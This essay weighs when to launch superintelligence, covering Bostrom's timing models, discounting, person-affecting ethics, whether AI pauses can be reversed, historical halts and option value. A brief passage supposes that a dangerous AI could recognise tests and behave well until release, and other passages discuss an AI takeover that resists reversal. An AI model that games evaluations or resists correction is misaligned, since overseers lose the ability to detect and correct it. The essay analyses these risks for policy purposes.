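In the timing model, delaying the launch allows more safety research, but people die while they wait. They have an average of 40 years left to live, so in the model 2.5% of them die each year before the launch. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, which raises the chance of success to 55%. Since 2.5% of people die during that year, each person's chance of reaching the long life is 97.5% × 55%, or 53.6%.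 This is higher than the 50% chance from launching today, so waiting is the better choice.

Now suppose the risk is 10%. A year of the same research lowers it to 9%, and each person's chance becomes 97.5% × 91%, or 88.7%. Launching today would give them 90%, so they should launch.

The best waiting time in general is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

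| Share of the risk that research removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

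If the initial risk is 50%, an early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research achieves almost nothing, people die of other causes during the wait and the launch gets no safer. If it removes 90% of the risk each year, nearly all the risk is gone in under two years. A long wait is best at rates in between, when research takes many years to make the launch safer but reduces the risk enough to justify the deaths during the delay.

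The level of risk at which people should stop waiting and launch depends on how fast research reduces the risk, not on how high the risk was at first. It is about 3% if research removes half the risk each year, 19% if it removes a tenth, and 69% if it removes a hundredth. So even people who wait as long as this rule requires may launch when extinction is more likely than not.

The model also overstates how many people die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year means about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come late in that period, and the model spreads them evenly. If the death rate is instead the real one, about 0.8% a year, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should initially wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. This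 threshold would rise as today's population aged.

Bostrom cites an earlier timing model, by Binder (2021), in which the danger of waiting comes from other threats to humanity's survival, such as war or engineered diseases. The model doesn't count ordinary deaths, so it suits the impersonal view. If those other threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity does best to wait until the AI risk is about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, this takes 29 years, compared with eight months in the table above. Research reduces the risk equally fast in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from whether the people who die while waiting count as a loss.

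A government that cares only about its own survival, and sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies, would launch an AI once the AI's risk fell to about 9%. Safety research that cut the risk from 20% to 8% could therefore lead that government to launch when the rest of humanity should still want to wait.

### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years, usually at 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. In the simplest case, a choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

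Discounting usually lengthens the best wait too, because it reduces the value of the centuries people would gain but not the danger of dying soon. With a 50% risk and research that removes 1% of it a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now. Discounting can even favour an earlier launch if that life is good enough, because impatient people want it sooner. When research is slow, the best launch date depends heavily on things nobody knows.

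Even a wonderful future doesn't justify every immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should wait if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. A better future also gives them more reason to avoid a failed launch, because they would lose more.

Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. He models this reluctance by making each extra year worth less than the one before, with three strengths taken from studies in health economics. Assuming discounting, a better life after launch, and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the strongest version gives a wait of 1.9 years for a 20% risk and 9 years for a 50% risk. Without this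 reluctance, the waits would be zero and 6.7 years.

He concludes that caution doesn't radically change the picture, but even his most cautious setting allows for fairly high risk. Leaving discounting aside, someone with those preferences would accept a 36% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Plenty of people would refuse that, and we can't tell from the model how long they should wait.

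### Moving fast and then pausing

The calculation so far assumes that research removes the same share of the risk every year. Bostrom thinks progress will speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists but is not yet fully deployed, because researchers could then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

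Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In many cases it is also best to build the system sooner than people otherwise would, because people die during any delay, and a year of delay before the system exists improves safety less than a year of delay afterward. He summarizes this plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Developers run a test each time they have removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing the test equals the risk at that moment. Under the best plan, they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. When the risk was low to begin with, they typically launch within a year or two.

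The recommendation to pause late depends on the burst of safety progress. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect this burst but no measurements of it. The testing version also assumes that a very dangerous system will usually fail its tests. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until its release might pass every time, and then the most dangerous systems would be among the first to launch. A late pause also requires someone who is able to stop at that point. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer leads and that any lead is a few months.

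Bostrom also acknowledges that the models treat the launch as a single event with a date that somebody can choose, and that real pauses can go wrong in many ways. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When readers challenged him online, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He regards it as one of several ethical views that each get some influence in a "moral parliament".

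### People who gain from waiting

Using an average remaining life of 40 years leaves out how much people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off should launch sooner than it would if it went by averages.

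In the model, young people have the opposite interest, so no launch date suits both a healthy 20-year-old and a 75-year-old with heart disease. The 20-year-old already has the low death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch. She loses almost no chance of survival by waiting a year, so if she cares only about the length of her life, she should keep waiting as long as research is still reducing the risk. This changes only as she ages and her death rate rises.

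Some people think that a life of about 70 years is already complete, and that living much longer adds little. If so, superintelligence would offer less to the old, while a failed launch would still take decades from the young, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less attractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine would relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued their time even in poor health, but their choices about months are weak evidence about the value of a thousand years.

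### Whether to count only existing people

Häggström calls the push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He complains that Bostrom can disown the paper's conclusions by saying he only calculated what one ethical view implies, while AI company leaders may read those conclusions as permission to race ahead. His more important objections are about what the calculation leaves out.

One omission from the calculation is future people. The person-affecting view, which supports leaving them out, has some appeal. As *Life Extension versus Replacement* observes, many people think it better to lengthen happy lives than to create new ones, even if the total welfare is the same. They would prefer one person living for 1,400 years to 35 people living for 40 years each in succession.

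But the view has trouble with cases in which a choice affects who will exist. Derek Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* describes a woman named Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease and live to 40, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would probably be well worth living. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* adds that the principles people use to deny that creating happy people is good also imply that creating miserable people isn't bad. On a strict version of this view, if a bad launch left humanity alive but miserable for centuries, the misery of everyone born later would be no reason to avoid the launch.

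Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores much of what existing people want. Jan Kulveit made the same point in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. He noted that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that, within families, grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancel out grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. That may be so, but it doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

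Others in the discussion disagreed about how many people care strongly about this. One pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Another cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

The answer changes even if people care only a little about later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the simple timing model gives a wait of about 9 years and a launch at a risk of 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at about 6%. Most of the fall in risk therefore requires only a fairly modest sacrifice, even with the model's exaggerated death rate. This is a good reason not to use the strictly person-affecting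 result as a rough guide for people with mixed views.

Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his formulas could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. As in Jones's model, a 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. In Bostrom's version, the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second trade-off, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse still, because it would probably leave no survivors.

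Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that the lottery leaves a few people with everything and the rest with nothing. The first reply is fair, although the paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The moral distinction helps less, since launching a system with a 97% chance of killing everybody is hardly letting technology progress. The reader's objection also applies to the timing model. When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the rule is to launch at a 19% risk, which counts the same as killing about 1.5 billion people so that the others can live much longer.

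Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. This seems reasonable to ask of a few companies that would be risking everyone's lives. But it doesn't settle how long to wait, because a majority could vote for a delay that people who are dying would not have accepted.

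### If AI replaced humanity

Some utilitarians criticise the case for delay on impersonal grounds. The argument in *Astronomical Waste* works best for a catastrophe like an asteroid impact, which would leave nobody to fill the future. An AI that killed or displaced humanity might build its own civilisation. If its members were conscious and lived well, much of the future's value would survive in the view of a strict utilitarian, who cares about welfare regardless of species. On this account, the usual case for delay depends on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species. Without that preference, the main victims of a takeover are the people alive at the time, who also lose most from delay.

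The argument for delaying AI to protect trillions of future lives is incomplete unless it explains why AI lives would be worth less. Two common explanations are that AIs may not be conscious, and that an AI that took power against its makers' wishes would have little reason to fill the universe with happy lives of any kind. Critics of delay reply that nobody knows whether either is true, and that an AI civilisation could just as easily be better than a human one.

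Not knowing which future would be better doesn't make the two equally good on average. Suppose an AI civilisation would on average be worth 99% as much as a human one. With a billion-year future, a takeover would then lose 1% of the total, and a ten-year delay would break even if it lowered the chance of a takeover by one in a million. So the argument against delay works only if AI successors would be almost exactly as good on average as people, or better. Even if they might be better, a utilitarian should want to find out whether these machines can feel anything before giving them the future permanently, and that research also takes time.

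People who favour delay can also say that they aren't strict utilitarians. They may think that the present generation owes something to its descendants, or expect later humans to share far more of their values than an AI would. Those are ordinary moral views, and calling them a bias towards one's own species doesn't refute them. But people who hold them can't claim that utilitarian arithmetic alone proves them right.

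### How much of the medicine needs superintelligence

The person-affecting case for speed assumes that people will keep dying at today's rate during a delay. Bostrom acknowledges that effective treatments for ageing, whether from weaker AI or from ordinary research, could push the best launch date back considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. Most people alive now could expect to live until then, and their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as over less than ten years at today's death rate.

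In his simple formula, if the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is eight months at a yearly death rate of 2.5%. At a death rate of 0.25%, it is about 24 years. In his more elaborate models, an even larger fall in the death rate lengthens the wait by less, because people are still impatient for a better life and most of the safety gains come early.

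Bostrom doesn't expect AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly, because new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But a superintelligence's medicines would also need testing and manufacture. Calculating the lives lost to a delay requires comparing how fast death rates would fall with superintelligence and with the AI that people could keep using in the meantime. Bostrom models several death rates during the wait but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

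Medical researchers could keep using existing AI during a pause in frontier development, so some medical progress would continue. If they could prevent half of today's deaths without superintelligence, a one-year delay would lose about 31 million lives instead of 62 million, and would have to reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8 to break even.

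## Testing whether a delay can be undone

The break-even figures for delays of one year or ten rest on the assumption that the delay ends on time and AI development then resumes where it stopped. Many people who favour caution assume the same, because it lets them argue that a needless delay is a far less serious mistake than a catastrophe. Critics reply that some losses from a delay are permanent, and that the delay itself might not end.

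### The asymmetry argument

Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, put the case for caution in a simple form. Geoff Ralston, who used to run the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked AI developers to halt work on systems that rapidly improve themselves. If people lose control of such systems, he wrote, they may never recover it, whereas stopping may bring some short-term economic pain. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

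- People can end a delay that proves unnecessary, and will then get nearly all the benefits they postponed.
- Nobody can undo an existential catastrophe.
- Whatever a needless delay does destroy for good is much smaller than what a catastrophe would destroy.

If all this is true, errors of caution do less harm than errors of haste. In the running example, a catastrophe loses 1,000 units and a delay loses 5, so haste is the worse mistake by a factor of 200. This makes caution easier to justify, but the common advice to choose caution when you can't tell which error you are about to make also depends on an estimate of how often a delay would prevent a catastrophe. If fewer than one such delay in 200 did, people who always waited would lose more than people who never did.

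Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* depends on being able to end a delay. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they deny that people must choose between having the benefits now and never having them. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats a delay as the permanent loss of AI. But they say the alternative to taking time is killing everyone, which assumes that disaster is nearly certain, and they take for granted that people who stop could start again.

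### Irreversible losses can be small

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined this kind of reasoning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), mostly as it applies to environmental policy. He pointed out that almost every choice involves some irreversible loss. Someone who plays tennis for an afternoon never gets that afternoon back. Making companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions may prevent permanent damage to the climate, but the money spent on the cuts can't be recovered and used for something else. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore forbid both cutting emissions and failing to cut them.

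Sunstein concluded that people have to weigh how large and how likely a loss is, as well as whether it is permanent. So critics have to do more than show that a delay would cause some permanent loss if they want to refute the asymmetry argument. A start-up that goes bankrupt during a pause may never reopen, but nobody would risk extinction to save it. The argument's defenders also need more than the fact that extinction is irreversible, because every death from a disease that AI might have cured is irreversible too.

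### Which AI disasters would be permanent

By definition, nobody can undo an existential catastrophe, since the term covers only extinction and permanent losses. It is unclear how many AI disasters would be of that kind.

Most of the harm AI has done so far can be undone. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, describes how security experts using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about two-thirds of the web. European governments took websites offline in October 2026 while they fixed the flaws. Even if criminals had found the flaws first, people could have repaired the software afterwards. People might also rebuild after a far worse disaster, such as an engineered disease that killed a tenth of humanity, although the deaths would be permanent.

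A takeover is different because the AI could resist attempts to reverse it. Ralston compares people in that position to chimpanzees, which have no chance of taking the planet back from humans. The comparison explains why a takeover might last, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

The asymmetry argument therefore supports delaying a system only if that system has some chance of causing extinction or a lasting takeover. A critic can accept the argument and still say that next year's model is too weak to cause either. If the critic is right, the model's likely harms are repairable, and the asymmetry gives no extra reason to delay it.

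### What people lose for good while they wait

People who die during a delay, about 170,000 a day, are the clearest exception to the claim that postponed benefits can be enjoyed later. If superintelligence arrives ten years late, its medicine will still reach others, but too late for anyone who died in the meantime.

Ralston agrees that advanced AI will save lives, but thinks specialised systems could save them. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, but not on narrow models like AlphaFold (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). During the pause, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, make them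 more reliable and help secure critical infrastructure.

Hendrycks added that the leading AI companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none. If that is right, a pause would interrupt less medical work than the companies' talk of curing diseases suggests. It would still interrupt some, because biologists and drug companies use general-purpose models even when the developer has no healthcare team. The exceptions make the permanent loss smaller, but nobody has measured by how much.

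Bostrom mentions another loss of this kind in his 2026 paper. A pause leaves people exposed for longer to dangers, from existing AI and from elsewhere, that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce. The PHP flaws are a small example of AI helping with defence, but the experts found them with existing AI, which Hendrycks's pause would have let them keep using.

### Whether a temporary halt would end

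Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Some could happen even if no pause began. For example, campaigners could lose credibility when no disaster follows, some could turn violent, or AI companies could unite to defend themselves and push safety researchers aside. He gives no probabilities, so a government can use the list to identify risks but not to judge how worried to be about them.

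The most serious problem for the asymmetry argument is a pause that people intend to be brief but never lift. Suppose that never having advanced AI would lose 500 units in the running example. A 1% chance that the delay becomes permanent then raises its expected loss from 5 units to about 10. To break even, the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by a full percentage point instead of half of one.

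In Bostrom's simplest model, a permanent ban is far worse than a temporary pause and almost as bad as extinction. People have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so they lose 1,360 years through a ban and 1,400 through extinction. If the launch after a pause would have been safe, each percentage point of probability that the pause never ends cancels almost a full point of risk reduction. A ban of sixty years would be long enough to have this effect for most people alive today.

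*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a halt might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. It attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing, and to the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so once a pause breaks the momentum, it may be very hard to get back. The result would probably be an "AI winter", a long period of little money and little progress.

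The market reaction to a recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the essay's example of investors taking fright. But one scare is poor evidence that they would stay away for good. Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, and both times the money eventually returned.

Even if it didn't, Moore's law would still continue in wolajacy's account, and that alone would eventually make up for the missing investment. If spending fell permanently to a hundredth of its present level, this would take about 13 years if computing per dollar doubled every two years, and about 20 if it doubled every three. Better algorithms would shorten this. So the argument supports fears that superintelligence would be long delayed, but not that it would never be built. A 13-year delay is still serious if only people alive now count, since by the earlier count of deaths it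 would have to lower the risk by about 10 percentage points to break even.

Bostrom also has nearly the opposite worry, that companies might go on making chips and improving algorithms during the pause, then apply all of it at once when the pause ended. AI might then advance explosively, which could be more dangerous than steady progress, and people would have had no practice in living with weaker systems. They could easily end the delay, but they couldn't return to where they were before it. The two risks partly offset each other, because a collapse in investment would leave fewer spare chips, and a large stock of spare chips would make it easier to restart.

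### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once paused, would never restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She thinks those who would rather not leave the decision to a later generation trust their own generation too much.

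She also argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, whose stakes she calls "minuscule" in comparison. She thinks badly designed rules would mostly slow AI by accident, so they would be small mistakes too.

Her ranking is right on the impersonal view, where a decade's delay loses only a tiny part of a long future. But if only people alive now count, a one-year delay can cause about 0.8% of the loss that extinction would. A few decades of delay add up to a large share, so the ranking then depends on her other claim, that a very long stop is unlikely. The comparison to someone on fire also assumes that the danger has already arrived, while a person who puts the risk at 1% is deciding whether a possible danger justifies a damaging precaution.

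Still, there is good reason to agree with her about long stops. Companies and governments want AI for profit and power, and the competition that makes a pause hard to start also makes it hard to maintain. A critic who says that rivals would never stop can't easily also warn that a pause might become permanent, unless some authority becomes strong enough to hold all the rivals back.

A long stop is more likely if people set a condition for resuming that nobody can meet. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, aims to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If Yampolskiy is right that lasting control is impossible, a halt with that condition would be permanent. Its supporters could reply that a halt should be permanent if lasting control is impossible.

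### Whether people could pause a second time

A mistaken pause could also make people less willing to pause later, a concern Bostrom puts first on his list. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.

In *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, Grace (2026) expects the reverse, arguing that people who have paused AI once will have the machinery to do it again and will know that it is possible. She adds that people can't count on stopping at the last moment, because stopping takes time and nobody can tell exactly how dangerous each new model is.

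One reader responded by citing the Covid-19 pandemic. Many people came to resent the restrictions, so the reader doubted that the world is better prepared for another pandemic than it was in 2020. Another replied that pausing AI research, unlike a lockdown, would hardly disturb most people's daily lives. That is plausible for a halt to training, but less so if the halt causes a recession, which is also on Bostrom's list. A third reader thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them. That estimate seems reasonable given how little evidence there is, and it provides no strong reason to pause early or to wait.

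### Losing the lead to a rival

Lifland quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who considers pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. A country that falls six months behind can sometimes catch up by spending more. But if its rival reached superintelligence in those six months, the rival might gain power that nobody could take back, and might also cause the catastrophe that the pause was meant to prevent.

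How long a country can safely wait depends on the size of its lead. In a forum exchange, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), one participant measured the American lead using the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, 2026, scored 162, a level an American model had first exceeded six months earlier, on April 23. Abu Baker concluded that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead. This seems right for one month, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so a pause by one country would have to end long before the safety work was done.

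Lifland would pause anyway, to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single company, which would stop its frontier training runs and move the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If other companies didn't follow, it would start training again.

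Most of the losses under these plans are recoverable, because the team stays together and everyone knows in advance that the halt may end. Their weak point is the decision to resume. Irving acknowledges that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Under an international agreement, each government would have to judge whether the others were cheating. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them.

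A halt that is easy to reverse may also achieve very little, even if the danger is real. According to the AI Futures Project's model, if a company postponed a training run by six weeks but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. The company would therefore lose almost nothing if the halt proved unnecessary.

### What enforcement could leave behind

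Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, was on the DealBook panel with Hendrycks and objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Weiss-Blatt similarly accuses the wider movement of turning philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Bostrom's list includes the danger that people build a strong apparatus to enforce the pause and the world becomes more totalitarian.

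Whether Hodak is right depends on what governments ban and for how long. The largest training runs need enormous data centres of specialised chips, so inspectors could monitor those without monitoring personal computers. But such monitoring gets harder with time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a run that fills a giant data centre today would need about a thousandth of the hardware in ten years. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

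Governments could slow this by banning research into better algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but they would have to monitor what researchers study and publish. So Hodak's description is exaggerated for a pause of a year or two on the largest training runs, but becomes more accurate as the pause gets longer and broader.

Laws that expire on a fixed date offer only partial protection. In 2001, Section 215 of the Patriot Act gave US investigators broad powers to demand business records. The powers were set to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, and they lapsed only in March 2020, more than 14 years late. A surveillance system might never be repealed if its operators could use it to prevent repeal, and a worldwide tyranny sustained this way would itself be an existential catastrophe.

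Some people would refuse the trade even if the surveillance were milder. Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose writer was so put off by the idea of a global regime for regulating intelligence that he or she would "rather roll the dice". The writer added, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Reece wasn't sure about all the implications. The writer is entitled to rank freedom above safety, but taking the risk would impose it on everyone else. It would also put freedom at risk, because people under an AI that they can't overrule wouldn't be living freely either.

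### How earlier halts ended

The best-known halt in science ended quickly. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued those rules in June 1976.

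Politicians could end a halt too. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months. It extended the halt once and let the work go ahead under local rules in February 1977.

The feared diseases never appeared, and the institutes began to loosen their rules in 1978. By then a California company had made human insulin with the new method, and US regulators approved it in October 1982. So the halt was probably an overcautious mistake that did little harm. But it covered only a few kinds of experiment in a small field, whose leading scientists had asked for it and wanted to resume. A halt to frontier AI would affect far more money, and many of the people bound by it would oppose it.

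Critics of a pause prefer the example of nuclear power. One reader of Grace's earlier post imagined a pause on electricity until nobody could be electrocuted, and said that nuclear power had been a real experiment of this kind. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for about three decades. The next ones they ordered and finished, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, came into service in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion, partly because few companies or workers had recent experience building reactors.

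Some losses during the delay were permanent. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Building more reactors instead of coal plants would have prevented more such deaths.

Orders for new US reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, as building became more expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors to operate, but it issued a full-power licence again in August 1980 and licensed more than forty others over the next nine years. The industry still shrank after the formal halt ended, because few utilities wanted to order reactors under the new rules and prices.

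The slowdown was not worldwide either. France chose a large nuclear programme in 1974 and got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1990. The nuclear case therefore supports wolajacy's worry about investment better than Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban. AI would follow the same course only if it became unattractive to investors in most countries at once.

In the most recent case, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* that the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government was worried that users could get around the models' safeguards and search software for weaknesses. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor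 and that a competitor's model had it too.

Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026). General access was due to return on July 1, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026). The episode lasted 19 days, during which another of Grace's readers predicted that supporters of a pause would push to extend it to development and eventually to make it permanent.

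The order shows that a government can stop the use of a leading model overnight and reverse the decision within weeks, even when no law sets an end date. It is weak evidence about a longer halt, because 19 days is too short for investors to leave or teams to break up. The order also stopped only the use of the models, not the training of new ones, and several of Grace's readers doubted that such a halt makes anyone safer.

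### A test for sorting the losses

A loss is recoverable if ending the delay is enough to restore what was lost. It is recoverable with further action if people would also have to do something else, such as spend money or repeal a law, and would still be able to do it. It is permanent if nobody could restore what was lost to those who lost it. The table classifies the losses above this way and lists what could make each one worse.

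| Loss | Class | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| A postponed training run | Recoverable | The team breaks up before the restart |
| Investment and skills | Recoverable at a price | Investors stay away for decades, as with American reactors |
| Willingness to pause again | Recoverable at a price | The next danger arrives before opinion recovers |
| A lead over a rival | Recoverable at a price | The rival reaches superintelligence first |
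| Freedom from surveillance | Recoverable at a price | The operators can prevent repeal |
| AI's benefits, under a ban with no end date | Recoverable at a price | The ban outlasts the people waiting |
| Lives that AI would have saved | Permanent | More people die as the delay goes on |
| Humanity's future, after extinction or a lasting takeover | Permanent | Nothing |

Most losses from a delay are recoverable at first, but several become permanent if the delay lasts long enough. A government can therefore limit the harm from a mistaken pause by setting an end date that only a fresh vote can extend, keeping research teams employed, and restricting inspections to large data centres. These measures don't help the people who die during the delay. Their deaths and human extinction are both permanent, so the distinction between recoverable and permanent losses doesn't help in weighing one against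 the other. They must be compared by the number of lives and the probabilities.

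## Setting the pace when waiting brings information

Most of the calculations so far treat the risk from AI as known and waiting as time for researchers to lower it. Waiting can also help people find out how large the risk is. That is useful even if nobody makes AI any safer, because people who discover a danger in time can decide not to go ahead.

### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this benefit in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using the example of a piece of wild land. In each of two periods, somebody chooses whether to develop it. Development is permanent. In the first period nobody knows whether the land will be worth more developed or wild, but by the second everyone does.

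An owner who ignores the coming information picks the use with the larger expected benefit. This undervalues leaving the land alone, because an owner who waits can still develop the land if that turns out to be better, while one who develops it can't change course. Option value is the difference between what waiting is worth to an owner who will use the new information and what it is worth to one who won't. It is never negative, because owners can ignore information that doesn't help them, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

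People seem to follow this logic at least roughly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less now if they expect to learn more before their later choices.

Option value does not rule out every permanent choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stressed in *Quasi-Option Value* that the owner should sometimes still develop the land immediately.

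### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology can be used in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields 10 units in each period it is used. If it is dangerous, using it yields nothing and causes a one-time loss of 100 units.

Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Waiting one period, learning the truth, and then using the technology only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though going ahead now has a positive value.

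The same calculation gives these values for other levels of risk:

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Going ahead now | Waiting and learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | 2 | 8.5 |
| 20% | −4 | 8 |

If the risk is below about 9%, going ahead at once is the best choice. Between 9% and 17%, going ahead now is better than giving up the technology, but waiting is better still. Critics who show that AI's expected benefits exceed its expected harms therefore still have to compare going ahead now with going ahead later. Above 17%, going ahead now is worse than giving up, but waiting can still be better than giving up, since it is worth 8 units at a risk of 20%.

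Adding more periods doesn't change the choice, because waiting still loses one period of benefits, worth an expected 9 units at a 10% risk, and avoids an expected loss of 10.

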